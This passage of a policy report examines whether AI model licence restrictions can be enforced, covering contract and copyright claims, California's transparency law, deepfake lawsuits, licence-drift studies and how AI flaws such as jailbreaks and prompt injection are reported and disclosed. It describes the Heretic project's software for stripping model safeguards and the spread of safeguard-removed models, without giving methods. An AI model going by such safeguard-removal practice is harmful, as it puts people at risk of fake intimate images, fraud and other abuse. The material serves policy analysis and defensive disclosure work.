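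Beth agreed to the pass-on clause and broke it, so the developer can sue her for breach if copyright law doesn't override the claim. Damages are meant to put the developer where it would have been if Beth had kept her promise. But the developer gave the model away, so it lost no fee, and it would struggle to prove that Carl would have obeyed the ban if he had seen it. The developer could seek an injunction ordering Beth to take her version down, but copies that others had downloaded would remain.

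Carl never agreed to anything, so the developer has no contract claim against him. If he had persuaded Beth to remove the terms, the developer could try to sue him for interfering with its contract, though courts have rejected similar claims over copied data. Here, he only found the model on a website.

If the developer held a copyright in the weights, it could sue Carl for infringement, because Beth had no authority to give the model away without the ban and his copy would be unlicensed. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, without proof of loss, if the owner registered the copyright in time. The developer could also ask the site to remove Beth's version as an infringing copy.

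| Who sues whom | If copyright doesn't protect the weights | If copyright protects the weights | Who pays for the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sues Beth | Breach of contract; perhaps an order to take the model down | Also infringement, with possible damages without proof of loss | The developer |
| Developer sues Carl | Probably no claim | Infringement | The developer |
| Dana sues Carl | Claims under laws on intimate images | The same claims | Dana, or a lawyer working for free |
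| Public prosecutor or city lawyer acts against Carl | Criminal or civil penalties | The same penalties | The public |

Dana was harmed most, but she probably can't enforce the licence because Carl promised nothing and Beth's promise was to the developer. Dana has to rely on laws that protect her whatever the licence says, such as the Take It Down Act, which in May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones.

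The developer may have reasons not to sue even if it can afford to. AI companies collect training data from websites whose terms often forbid it, and Henderson and Lemley point out that if a company succeeds in enforcing its own terms, the ruling could help those websites sue the company. A defeat could encourage courts to reject such terms in other cases. The developer would bear these risks, while Dana would get most of the benefit.

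If the developer had hosted the model instead, it might have stopped Carl by closing his account, without going to court.

### Europe and Britain

Contract claims may be stronger in Europe, which has no close equivalent of American copyright preemption. In Ryanair v PR Aviation (2015), Ryanair's website required users to tick a box accepting terms that banned commercial data collection. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protected the flight data, EU database law left Ryanair free to restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. The ruling predates Brexit, so it is also a starting point in Britain. A developer could make the same argument about weights released under terms that users click to accept.

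This wouldn't help the developer against Carl, who accepted nothing. British law lets people outside a contract enforce a term if the contract says they may. A developer could therefore write a licence that gave victims like Dana a right to sue users who agreed to the licence, much as Kyle Mitchell suggested for RAILs.

Ownership of the weights is still doubtful. Henderson and Lemley cite research that finds similar problems with copyright in weights under EU law. The EU's database right rewards substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data, but it protects only collections of independent items, and a single weight means little on its own. Developers have a better argument under Britain's 1988 copyright act, which treats whoever arranged for a computer-generated work to be made as its author. They would still have to show that the weights are an original work of a protected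 kind, and the British government consulted in December 2024 on removing this protection.

In November 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions about whether models contain copies of their training data. The High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion's weights don't store the photographs used to train it, while a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics. Neither conclusion helps developers much in claiming copyright in their own weights. If a model contains other people's work, those people own that part, and if it contains none, the developer can't easily call it a compilation.

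### California's rules for licensed models

Legislators can back a licence term with a law, so that enforcing it no longer depends entirely on copyright or contract. California did this for one narrow purpose in its AI Transparency Act, which requires developers of systems that generate images, video or audio to embed a hidden marker showing where the content came from. CalMatters reports that the Act took effect on 2 August 2026.

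The original version of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* made developers require licensees by contract to preserve the marking function. If a developer knew that a licensee had disabled it, the developer had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. This rule was in force for only about eight weeks before California replaced it on 30 September through a new law, SB 1000, which took effect immediately.

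Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains the new procedure:

1. The developer tells licensees about their duties under the Act.
2. If it learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and sharing it, including any copies, and to report what it did.
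4. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it has done neither, the developer must inform the state's attorney general.

Developers don't have to monitor or investigate licensees, so a developer that does neither may never have to act. SB 1000 widened the Act by removing a threshold that had exempted systems with a million or fewer monthly users, so the Act now covers many small developers of open image generators if Californians can use their systems.

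Henderson and Lemley doubted that the original Act would achieve much if developers couldn't enforce the licence term. This seems too pessimistic, because the Act itself required licensees to stop using the system after revocation, and let the attorney general and local government lawyers sue any that didn't for an injunction and legal fees. These lawyers would be enforcing a public duty, so they wouldn't have to prove that the developer owned the weights. They might still have to prove that the defendant was a licensee, which could be difficult if it had downloaded a reposted copy without accepting any terms.

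In the earlier example, the Act could apply to Beth if she had disabled the marking function and the developer could identify her. Applying it to Carl would be much harder. TechInformed reports that sites that host generative AI models will have their own duties from 1 January 2027. Those duties may make it harder to repost models that don't comply. But the Act concerns hidden markers, so it doesn't give legal force to a ban on harassment or fake nudes.

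### San Francisco's suit over fake nude images

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of the 16 most-visited websites that turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Chiu's office said people had made these services possible by training open-source image models on pornography. The city sued under state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and under California's law against unfair competition. These claims didn't rely on a model licence, so the city didn't need to find out which model each site used or whether its owner had accepted a licence.

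Briver, a company accused of running two of the sites, reached the first settlement in 2025. It agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on operating any such website, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). By then, ten sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, partly because some companies that manage web addresses had agreed to help.

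The case has moved slowly. Mantzarlis (2026) interviewed Chiu 18 months after the suit began for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. By then, the city had served eight defendants with court papers and settled with two. It expected to win by default against at least three others and was still trying to serve another. Eleven of the sites it originally targeted had closed, at least in California.

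Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn predicted that Chiu would have difficulty with the suit because so many defendants were abroad (Fortune, 2024). She thought that if site owners ignored the suit, the city could win by default and might get their sites taken down through orders affecting the companies that register web addresses. A model developer suing over its licence would also have to find these defendants and prove which model they had used. Chiu told Mantzarlis that victims can almost never tell which website made an image, so tracing the image to a model would be even harder.

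The suit has changed what some operators can do, but there is no evidence that it has reduced the number of fake images, which people can also make with phone apps. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chiu demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 such apps and threatened penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. Google removed all five that Chiu had identified in its store. Apple removed three of its eight and told the developers of four others to fix violations or face removal. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, had found about 100 such apps across the two stores, with an estimated 480 million downloads.

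### Whether legislators should draw the line

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators, not AI companies, should decide which uses to forbid. A company can write whatever terms suit it, without the public political process that laws go through, and enforce them only against people it wants to stop. A law can also bind Carl, who never saw the licence. The San Francisco case supports this conclusion for serious harm done with open-weight models. The city has obtained a penalty, a permanent ban and the closure of several sites, while Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over such images.

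But laws leave gaps too. The First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents US legislators from banning much hate speech and disinformation, whereas a private company can forbid both. Henderson and Lemley regard this as an advantage of private terms. Fake intimate images are easier to ban, though legal experts warned that even San Francisco's suit might provoke free-speech challenges (Daily Journal, *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case*, 2025). Laws that control the models themselves could face further objections. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any government system for licensing them should include free-speech protections.

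A licence can also forbid conduct at an earlier stage than the law does. The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish fake nudes or threaten to, but a licence can forbid making them at all. This helps little with open-weight models if nobody can enforce the licence against the person making the images. It helps more with hosted models because the developer can close that person's account. Henderson and Lemley's conclusion is therefore much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

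Even an unenforceable licence might influence companies that want to avoid an expensive lawsuit, including one they would probably win. Henderson and Lemley worry that such a licence also discourages honest researchers from testing a model's safeguards, without stopping people who intend harm.

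## Whether users follow licence restrictions in practice

A pass-on clause should keep a developer's restrictions attached to a model however many people copy and adapt it. Licences are public, so researchers can check whether later versions keep the terms, but they can rarely see whether users obey them. Most of the evidence therefore concerns licence drift, the loss or change of terms as a model spreads.

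### From models to software

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected details of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and picked out 9,112 popular ones. They searched GitHub for Python files that named any of these models, then analysed the code to make sure it loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models. They used an automated scanner to identify the licences in each project, then compared these with the licences of the models it used.

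Of the 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% broke the team's compatibility rules. In almost all of these cases, the model had restrictive terms and the project had a permissive licence. Models under AI-specific licences, which often contain use restrictions, accounted for 85% of the conflicts.

| Type of licence on the model | Links where the project had the same type |
|---|---|
| Permissive, such as MIT or Apache 2.0 | 91.9% |
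| Copyleft (adapted versions must keep the same terms) | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (a weaker form of copyleft) | 1.7% |
| AI-specific | 0.4% |

A project's licence may cover only the code its developers wrote, so these apparently widespread violations may not be violations. Suppose a programmer publishes a summarising tool under the MIT licence, and the tool downloads a Llama model from Hugging Face when somebody runs it. The programmer hasn't put Llama under the MIT licence and arguably hasn't distributed it, because the user gets the weights from Hugging Face on Meta's terms.

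Jewitt and colleagues accept that an application's code can have a different licence, as long as the application includes the model's original terms. Few projects seem to include those terms, since AI-specific licences made up only 0.2% of the licences found in the projects. But a project that doesn't distribute the model may have no duty to include its terms, and a program that loads a model doesn't necessarily come with a copy of it.

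The result also depends heavily on the compatibility rules. The share of conflicting links is 3.2% under the European Union's rules and 1.1% under those of an earlier research team. Both sets of rules were written for ordinary software and can miss restrictions specific to AI, so these figures are probably too low, while the 35.5% figure is probably too high. The 0.4% figure is good evidence that hardly any projects repeat a model's restrictions to their own users, but it doesn't mean that the other 99.6% broke the licence.

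Drift of this kind matters much less for hosted models. In a preliminary analysis, the team found that 81.5% of projects using proprietary models through an API also had permissive licences. The provider's terms still apply, because whoever runs the program normally needs an account with the provider and must accept those terms to get one.

### Adapted models and missing licence texts

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared the licence labels of adapted models with those of the models they came from. The labels differed in 15% of about 320,000 pairs. A fine-tuned model contains the original's weights in altered form, so its developer can't argue that a new licence covers only separate code.

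Most of the changes went in the same direction. The team arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best matched the changes, and 84% of the changes fitted it. The order started with Google's Gemma terms and ran broadly from commercial and restrictive licences to permissive and copyleft ones, with exceptions such as a RAIL label that came after Apache 2.0. When a model adapted from Gemma had a new label, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, despite Google's pass-on clause.

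This is better evidence of lost obligations than the software audit, but the 15% covers changes between licences of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often use restrictions disappear. A licence label can also be wrong, or incomplete if the developer put the original terms in a separate file.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers are drawn to openness more than they fear legal enforcement. Carelessness could also explain much of the drift. They found that adapted models' cards were on average about half as long as the originals', and that about 30% of adapted models had cards labelled as automatically generated. A developer who lets a program write the card may not have thought about the licence either.

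*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) supports this explanation. It audited 4,077 models labelled with the permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause, which require little more than keeping the licence text and the copyright notice. It found that 95.8% of the models lacked the licence text, which leaves users unsure what rights they have. Even when a model came with both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice. The audit didn't cover use restrictions. But people gain almost nothing by leaving out a short credit, and that so many do it anyway suggests that missing terms are often an oversight rather than a sign that someone plans to do what the terms forbid.

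Programmers commonly document licences for their own code but haven't carried the habit over to models. In that audit, 74.2% of the applications had both a licence text and a copyright notice.

All three studies found that licence obligations get lost as work passes from one developer to the next. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because the same five researchers wrote both audits and all three studies relied on information from Hugging Face. None of them examined whether anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose, and whether someone keeps or deletes Llama's licence file does not show whether they obey the restrictions in it. Losing the terms does weaken any effect that depends on people reading them, because those who get a model from a third party may never see them.

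### Closed accounts, removals and the Heretic notice

Providers of hosted models can enforce their terms by closing accounts, but outsiders learn about these closures mainly from the companies, as when OpenAI reported that it had disrupted state-linked groups.

A developer that releases open weights usually has to persuade somebody else to act. After the first LLaMA model leaked, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice, and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories without waiting for a court to rule on Meta's claim. A developer with doubtful rights can therefore get material taken down, because a hosting site may prefer to comply rather than defend a stranger's upload. However, Meta's notice concerned unauthorised copying, not harmful use.

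Copies of open models with their safeguards removed now circulate widely. Hugging Face had about ten times as many copies of one common type in May 2026 as in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

In May 2026 a representative of Meta sent a legal notice to one publisher of such copies, the Heretic project, which makes software for removing safeguards. The project withdrew all the altered Llama models from the repositories it controlled. This account comes from the project's own statement, as summarised in Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. The specific legal claims were not fully public, according to AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project*, so it is unclear whether Meta relied on its ban on circumventing safeguards, on copyright or on something else.

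The episode shows that a letter can get altered models withdrawn when the publisher is easy to find and doesn't want a lawsuit. The letter probably did little to reduce the overall supply of such models, because Heretic withdrew only its own copies, kept its software available and said it was working on ways to distribute its models without depending on any single provider. Developers who release newer models under Apache 2.0 or MIT have no use restrictions to base such a letter on.

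Hosting sites also have their own rules. Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site took down an altered model openly marketed for offensive hacking in early October 2026. It left up other altered models by the same person, as well as models by other people that were also marketed for attacks, and did not answer questions about why. Enforcement is difficult partly because security researchers also use models with their safeguards removed, so the removal doesn't prove a model was designed for crime.

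A hosting site can enforce its own rules whether or not an upload breaches the model's licence. The licence is most useful to the site when an upload breaks only the developer's terms, as an altered Llama model with no stated criminal purpose might. It also gives the developer a reason to complain, which could matter more, because someone has to alert the site to one upload among millions.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

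Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, was about restrictions in a contract with one very large customer, whereas a public licence applies to users the developer doesn't know.

Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had used special government versions of Claude since March 2025, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

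In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in part that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written for what AI had made possible.

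On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cancelled its contracts with the company, the latter according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

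The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to fight two cases. On 27 August the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the designation under one of the laws was illegal. It added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The vote was 2–1, and the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing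 the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse thought it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic could have enforced the two bans, because nobody had accused the department of breaking them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the restrictions as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model after supplying it. Although the models' weights were never public, Anthropic had little more technical control in this setting than the publisher of an open-weight model.

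The department might therefore have broken the terms without Anthropic noticing, but it pressed for their removal instead. This suggests that a large organisation may treat a contract as binding even when the supplier can't check compliance. Politics is another possible explanation, since the California court concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company. But that motive explains the punishment better than the original request, which came months earlier.

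Little of this carries over to a public licence. Anthropic knew its customer, negotiated the wording and could refuse to supply later models. Meta has no such relationship with most people who download Llama. Meta says it considers requests for forbidden uses case by case, so a large company might negotiate an exception. The Pentagon also had far more power over Anthropic than an ordinary user has over a model's developer. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If the department uses their models for the same purposes, Anthropic's refusal may have changed which company's model it uses without preventing any harm.

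### Cautious companies and shared norms

Restrictions are most likely to influence organisations that have a reputation, assets and lawyers. The team behind Llama 3.1 Swallow, a set of adapted Llama models, trained two of them partly on text generated by Google's Gemma 2. Swallow LLM's *Regarding the License and Terms of Use Amendment for Llama 3.1 Swallow* explains that the team at first told users they only had to follow Meta's licence. The team later decided that the two models also counted as derivatives of Gemma under Google's terms, and amended its own terms to include Google's. CrowdStrike, a large security company, reproduces Meta's (2024) Llama 3.1 licence in its product documentation.

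These organisations passed the terms on, which most projects don't, but neither example shows anyone giving up a use because the licence forbade it. If a company cancels a product after its lawyer reads Llama's terms, the public will probably never hear about it. Public records therefore tend to understate both deterrence and unreported violations.

Supporters also hope that restrictions will shape what developers consider acceptable, even where nobody enforces them. The spread of similarly worded clauses across licences gives this some support. The drift towards permissive labels counts against it, as do Google and Meta's decisions to drop restrictions from newer models. Some developers reject the norm outright. Michigan Public reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what AI models may do. If there is a norm, it seems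 strongest among developers who were already unlikely to cause deliberate harm. These developers can still cause harm by accident, so a ban on unsupervised medical advice, for example, may be more useful than a ban on fraud.

### Tracking compliance

In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), McDuff and colleagues argue that the next step is to build tools that track both the adoption of use restrictions and whether people follow them. Tracking the terms is already feasible. The 2025 audit included a prototype that compares licences and suggests compatible ones, and Jewitt and colleagues calculated that a different choice of licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in software projects. A hosting site could run a similar check on each uploaded model and warn, for example, anyone about to publish a version of an older Gemma model under Apache 2.0, so that more users would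 at least see the restrictions.

Tracking what people do with a model is much harder. A platform that serves open models could check a random sample of requests for uses the licence forbids and publish the rate, if its privacy terms allowed it. Researchers could inspect public apps. Neither method would cover models running on private computers.

Neither the studies of licence drift nor the record of removals measures how much harm the restrictions prevented. Google's earlier Gemma terms forbid sexual chatbots but Gemma 4's licence does not, which allows a rough test of whether restrictions affect conduct. If the ban deterred developers, sexual chatbots should make up a larger share of the apps built on Gemma 4 than of those built on earlier versions. Researchers would need to make the same comparison for a model family whose licence stayed the same, because demand for such apps may have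 grown anyway.

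## Receiving and handling reports of flaws

A reporting channel lets users and outside researchers tell a developer what is wrong with a model. Software companies argued for decades over how such channels should work, and AI developers have adopted most of the practices they settled on. Those practices suit security holes in the software around a model better than they suit bad answers from the model itself.

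### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. The US government responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University to give people one place to report security problems. CERT/CC passed reports of security flaws to the software's makers and generally kept the details secret until a fix existed.

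Critics objected that a company had little reason to hurry a repair while its customers didn't know about the flaw, and that those customers couldn't protect themselves if attackers had already found it. From 1993, people who took this view published full details of flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq, sometimes without warning the company first. Full disclosure embarrassed companies into making repairs, but it also gave instructions to attackers who would never have found the flaws on their own.

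Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between keeping a flaw secret and publishing it immediately. Whoever finds the flaw tells the company privately, and the company knows that the flaw will be made public after a set period. CERT/CC adopted a default time limit in 2000, and its staff later wrote a handbook, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017). The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing information about flaws, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company between those two steps.

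A typical report about ordinary software goes through these steps:

1. The company publishes an address or form for reports.
2. It acknowledges each report, so the finder knows that somebody has read it.
3. In triage, staff try to reproduce the flaw, weed out duplicates and false alarms, and decide what to fix first.
4. They score its severity from 0 to 10, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).
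5. The flaw gets an identifier in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).
6. The company and the finder keep the details secret for an agreed period, the embargo. The security firm Trail of Bits, for example, gives companies 90 days to produce a fix under Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.
7. The company releases the fix.
8. It publishes an advisory explaining who is affected and what to do, and credits the finder.

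Before the CVE catalogue began in 1999, companies and security tools often had different names for the same flaw, so a customer who received two warnings couldn't easily tell whether they were about the same one. If someone who finds a flaw can't reach the company, or disagrees with it, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in.

### A wrong dose, reported

To see how these steps work for a model, take the invented one that lists drugs and doses from hospital letters. Suppose a pharmacist notices that it sometimes writes "milligrams" where the letter has "micrograms", making the dose a thousand times too high.

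A user who has never dealt with the model's developer, only with a clinic program made by another company, will probably complain to the clinic or to that company. Someone there then has to realise that the fault may lie in the model. If the developer's only published address is for security holes, the report may reach a team that doesn't know what to do with it.

Triage is harder too, because the fault appears only some of the time. Suppose the model makes this mistake on 2% of letters that mention micrograms. If an engineer tries ten such letters, there is an 82% chance that all ten will be right (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), and the engineer may close the report as a false alarm. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found five that excluded some AI flaws because they were hard to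 reproduce. One was Meta, which said such problems "cannot consistently be reproduced". A useful report about a model therefore gives the number of trials, the number of failures, the model version and the settings, whereas a report about ordinary software might need only one example.

Once the engineer has seen the mistake, its cause could be in any part of the system. The training data may have contained mistyped letters. The model may have learned the units badly, a filter meant to catch implausible doses may have missed this one, or the clinic program's prompt may have caused the error. The engineer can narrow this down by running the same letters without the clinic program, and then without the filter. With open weights, anyone can also compare a fine-tuned version with the original. But an outsider testing a hosted model sees only its answers. CERT/CC lists things that make disclosure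 difficult and marks how much each affects AI compared with other kinds of system. The first is limited instrumentation, meaning that an analyst often can't attach measuring tools to the system.

People often disagree about whether a model has done anything wrong. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, a 2021 slide deck from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, whether or not anyone has written the policy down. The unwritten policy is fairly obvious for a bank's website, but not for a chatbot that flatters its users. Seven of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied excluded some AI reports because the model was behaving as expected. A good limitation statement can settle some of these disputes. If the developer has published a 3% error rate, a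 report of errors in 3% of letters adds nothing new, but a report of errors in 20% of letters is new information.

### Scores and identifiers

CVSS was not made for faults like the wrong dose. It measures damage to the confidentiality of data, to its integrity (whether an attacker can alter it) and to the availability of the system. Version 3.1 gives each of these a value of 0 for no damage, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high, and combines the three values into an impact figure:

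impact = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw a score of 0 if it has no impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, however easily the flaw occurs. A flaw that let anyone on the internet read a clinic's records, but not alter them, would typically score 7.5. A dosing model that recommends a wrong dose, but leaks no data, gives an attacker no control and keeps running, would score 0 if someone applied the definitions literally. A scorer could stretch "integrity" to cover the wrong dose, but two scorers might well stretch it differently. Version 4.0, released in 2023, lets scorers record risks to human safety, but this doesn't raise the base score.

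Some developers have written their own severity scales. Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws, and Google combines assessments of a flaw's impact and probability, according to Piao and colleagues. A developer's own scale can fit its product better, but customers can't use it to compare flaws in two companies' models.

In its slides, the Software Engineering Institute asked what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers. An ordinary CVE entry lists the affected versions of a product, so customers can check whether they have one. An entry for an open-weight model could list the original file but not every fine-tuned descendant, and nobody would know which descendants still had the fault without testing them. Customers of a hosted model have nothing to install, so its developer may see no need for an identifier. The clinic would still want one, because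 it has to find and recheck the drug lists that the faulty version produced.

### Flaws that several developers share

Developers use the same data and software and build on one another's models, so a single report may concern many of them. One recent case involves the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in products built around the protocol and got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. The researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems. The firm said that by late November 2026 companies had released fixes for the five flaws it had identified publicly, but many of those it had reported privately still had none.

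Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to locate each company's contact, follow its rules and negotiate a separate embargo with it. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated February 2025, asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each one separately. That is reasonable for a single company, but the first company to publish may expose all the others. Reporting may also have little effect. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers reported one weakness to the makers of several commercial language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the makers did not fix the weakness at the time.

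The coordinator CERT/CC runs a platform called VINCE, where finders and companies can work on a case together. In 2023 the Software Engineering Institute decided that AI needed its own response team (Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*). FLARE-AI, a newer system for reporting flaws in AI, now feeds into VINCE. CERT/CC and the AI team review the reports and, when they think it worthwhile, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models (Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*).

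This saves the finder a lot of work. It also requires a team whose parent organisation developed through handling security holes to judge disputed model behaviour. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a separate process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, because people were reporting harm from AI in an ad hoc way and no structured process existed for flaws in the algorithms themselves.

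### Where to draw the line

Transluce, an evaluator now working with OpenAI, has published an unusually clear rule for separating the two kinds of flaw. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, a reproducible flaw counts as a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions. It must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious people must be able to exploit it in a way that gives them real help and could soon lead to concrete harm. It must also have a specific, feasible technical fix.

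Transluce normally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before it tells the public. It classes nearly everything else, including flattery, deception, manipulation and harm to users' mental health, as behavioural flaws, and decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of them. The table applies the conditions to four invented reports.

| Report | Clearly defined and agreed to be bad? | Could attackers soon do harm with it? | Feasible, specific fix? | Result |
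|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer can read other customers' conversations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Security vulnerability |
| One method defeats a hosted model's safeguards on biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Probably | Security vulnerability |
| The model mistakes micrograms for milligrams | Yes | No | Perhaps | Behavioural flaw |
| The model encourages a user's delusions | Mostly | No | Unclear | Behavioural flaw |

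Behavioural flaws can be serious, since the dosing mistake could kill someone. Whether to delay disclosure should depend on whether secrecy helps. A few weeks of silence may protect people from attackers while the developer repairs a flaw, but silence about the dosing mistake only leaves pharmacists without a warning. Transluce similarly includes in its list of factors whether public knowledge would help consumers choose safer products without giving attackers much help.

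The condition about fixes is the weakest of the three. Nobody can patch every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so a method that defeats its safeguards may fail the condition and count as merely behavioural, even though it is more dangerous than the same flaw in a hosted model. Transluce handles such cases with an exception that lets it withhold information that would mainly help malicious people, "especially for open weight models". This seems to give the right result, though indirectly.

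Transluce may also keep back some of the inputs that trigger a flaw, for use in a retest.

Developers define which flaws they will handle mainly through what their reporting programmes accept. Piao and colleagues found 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI flaws by August 2025, and counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw.

| Type of report | Times accepted | Times excluded |
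|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its outputs) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (plausible but false output) | 1 | 6 |

The companies readily accept reports of flaws that threaten their data or intellectual property, but are much less willing to accept reports of bad output. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Amazon considered such problems a matter of responsible use, with no clear effect on security. OpenAI excluded some because it couldn't fix them directly.

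These are fair reasons not to pay for a report, but companies should still want to receive it. Several accept unpaid reports through another channel. Anthropic, for instance, excludes tests of its models from its security policy but invites people to send jailbreaks and safety concerns to a separate address. Where no such channel exists, the excluded reports may be the ones that matter most to the public. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents involving AI companies and found that most of the incidents concerned harmful content, not technical security. Journalists and users submit many of those incidents, so the records probably favour harm that is easy to see, but the mismatch with the policies is large enough to take seriously.

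### How many companies can receive a report

Of the 264 companies in the same survey, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting flaws at all.

| Channel | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Programme that pays for valid reports (a bug bounty) | 40% |
| Disclosure policy without payment | about 16% |
| Only an email address or similar contact | 8% |
| None | 36% |

Only 8% of the companies that develop models had no channel for reporting flaws, a much lower share than among the rest. Among companies selling platforms for data science and machine learning, 68% had none. A pharmacist's complaint is therefore most likely to get stuck at a downstream company before it reaches the model's developer.

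Having a channel also doesn't guarantee that reports are handled well. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% included a commitment about response times, compared with 31% of those that didn't mention it. Research on ordinary bug bounties has repeatedly found that people who report flaws complain of slow replies, arguments over severity and little feedback. The same research suggests that bounties bring in more reports, often for less than a company would spend finding the flaws itself, but it doesn't show how many attacks the programmes prevented.

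### Legal protection for testers

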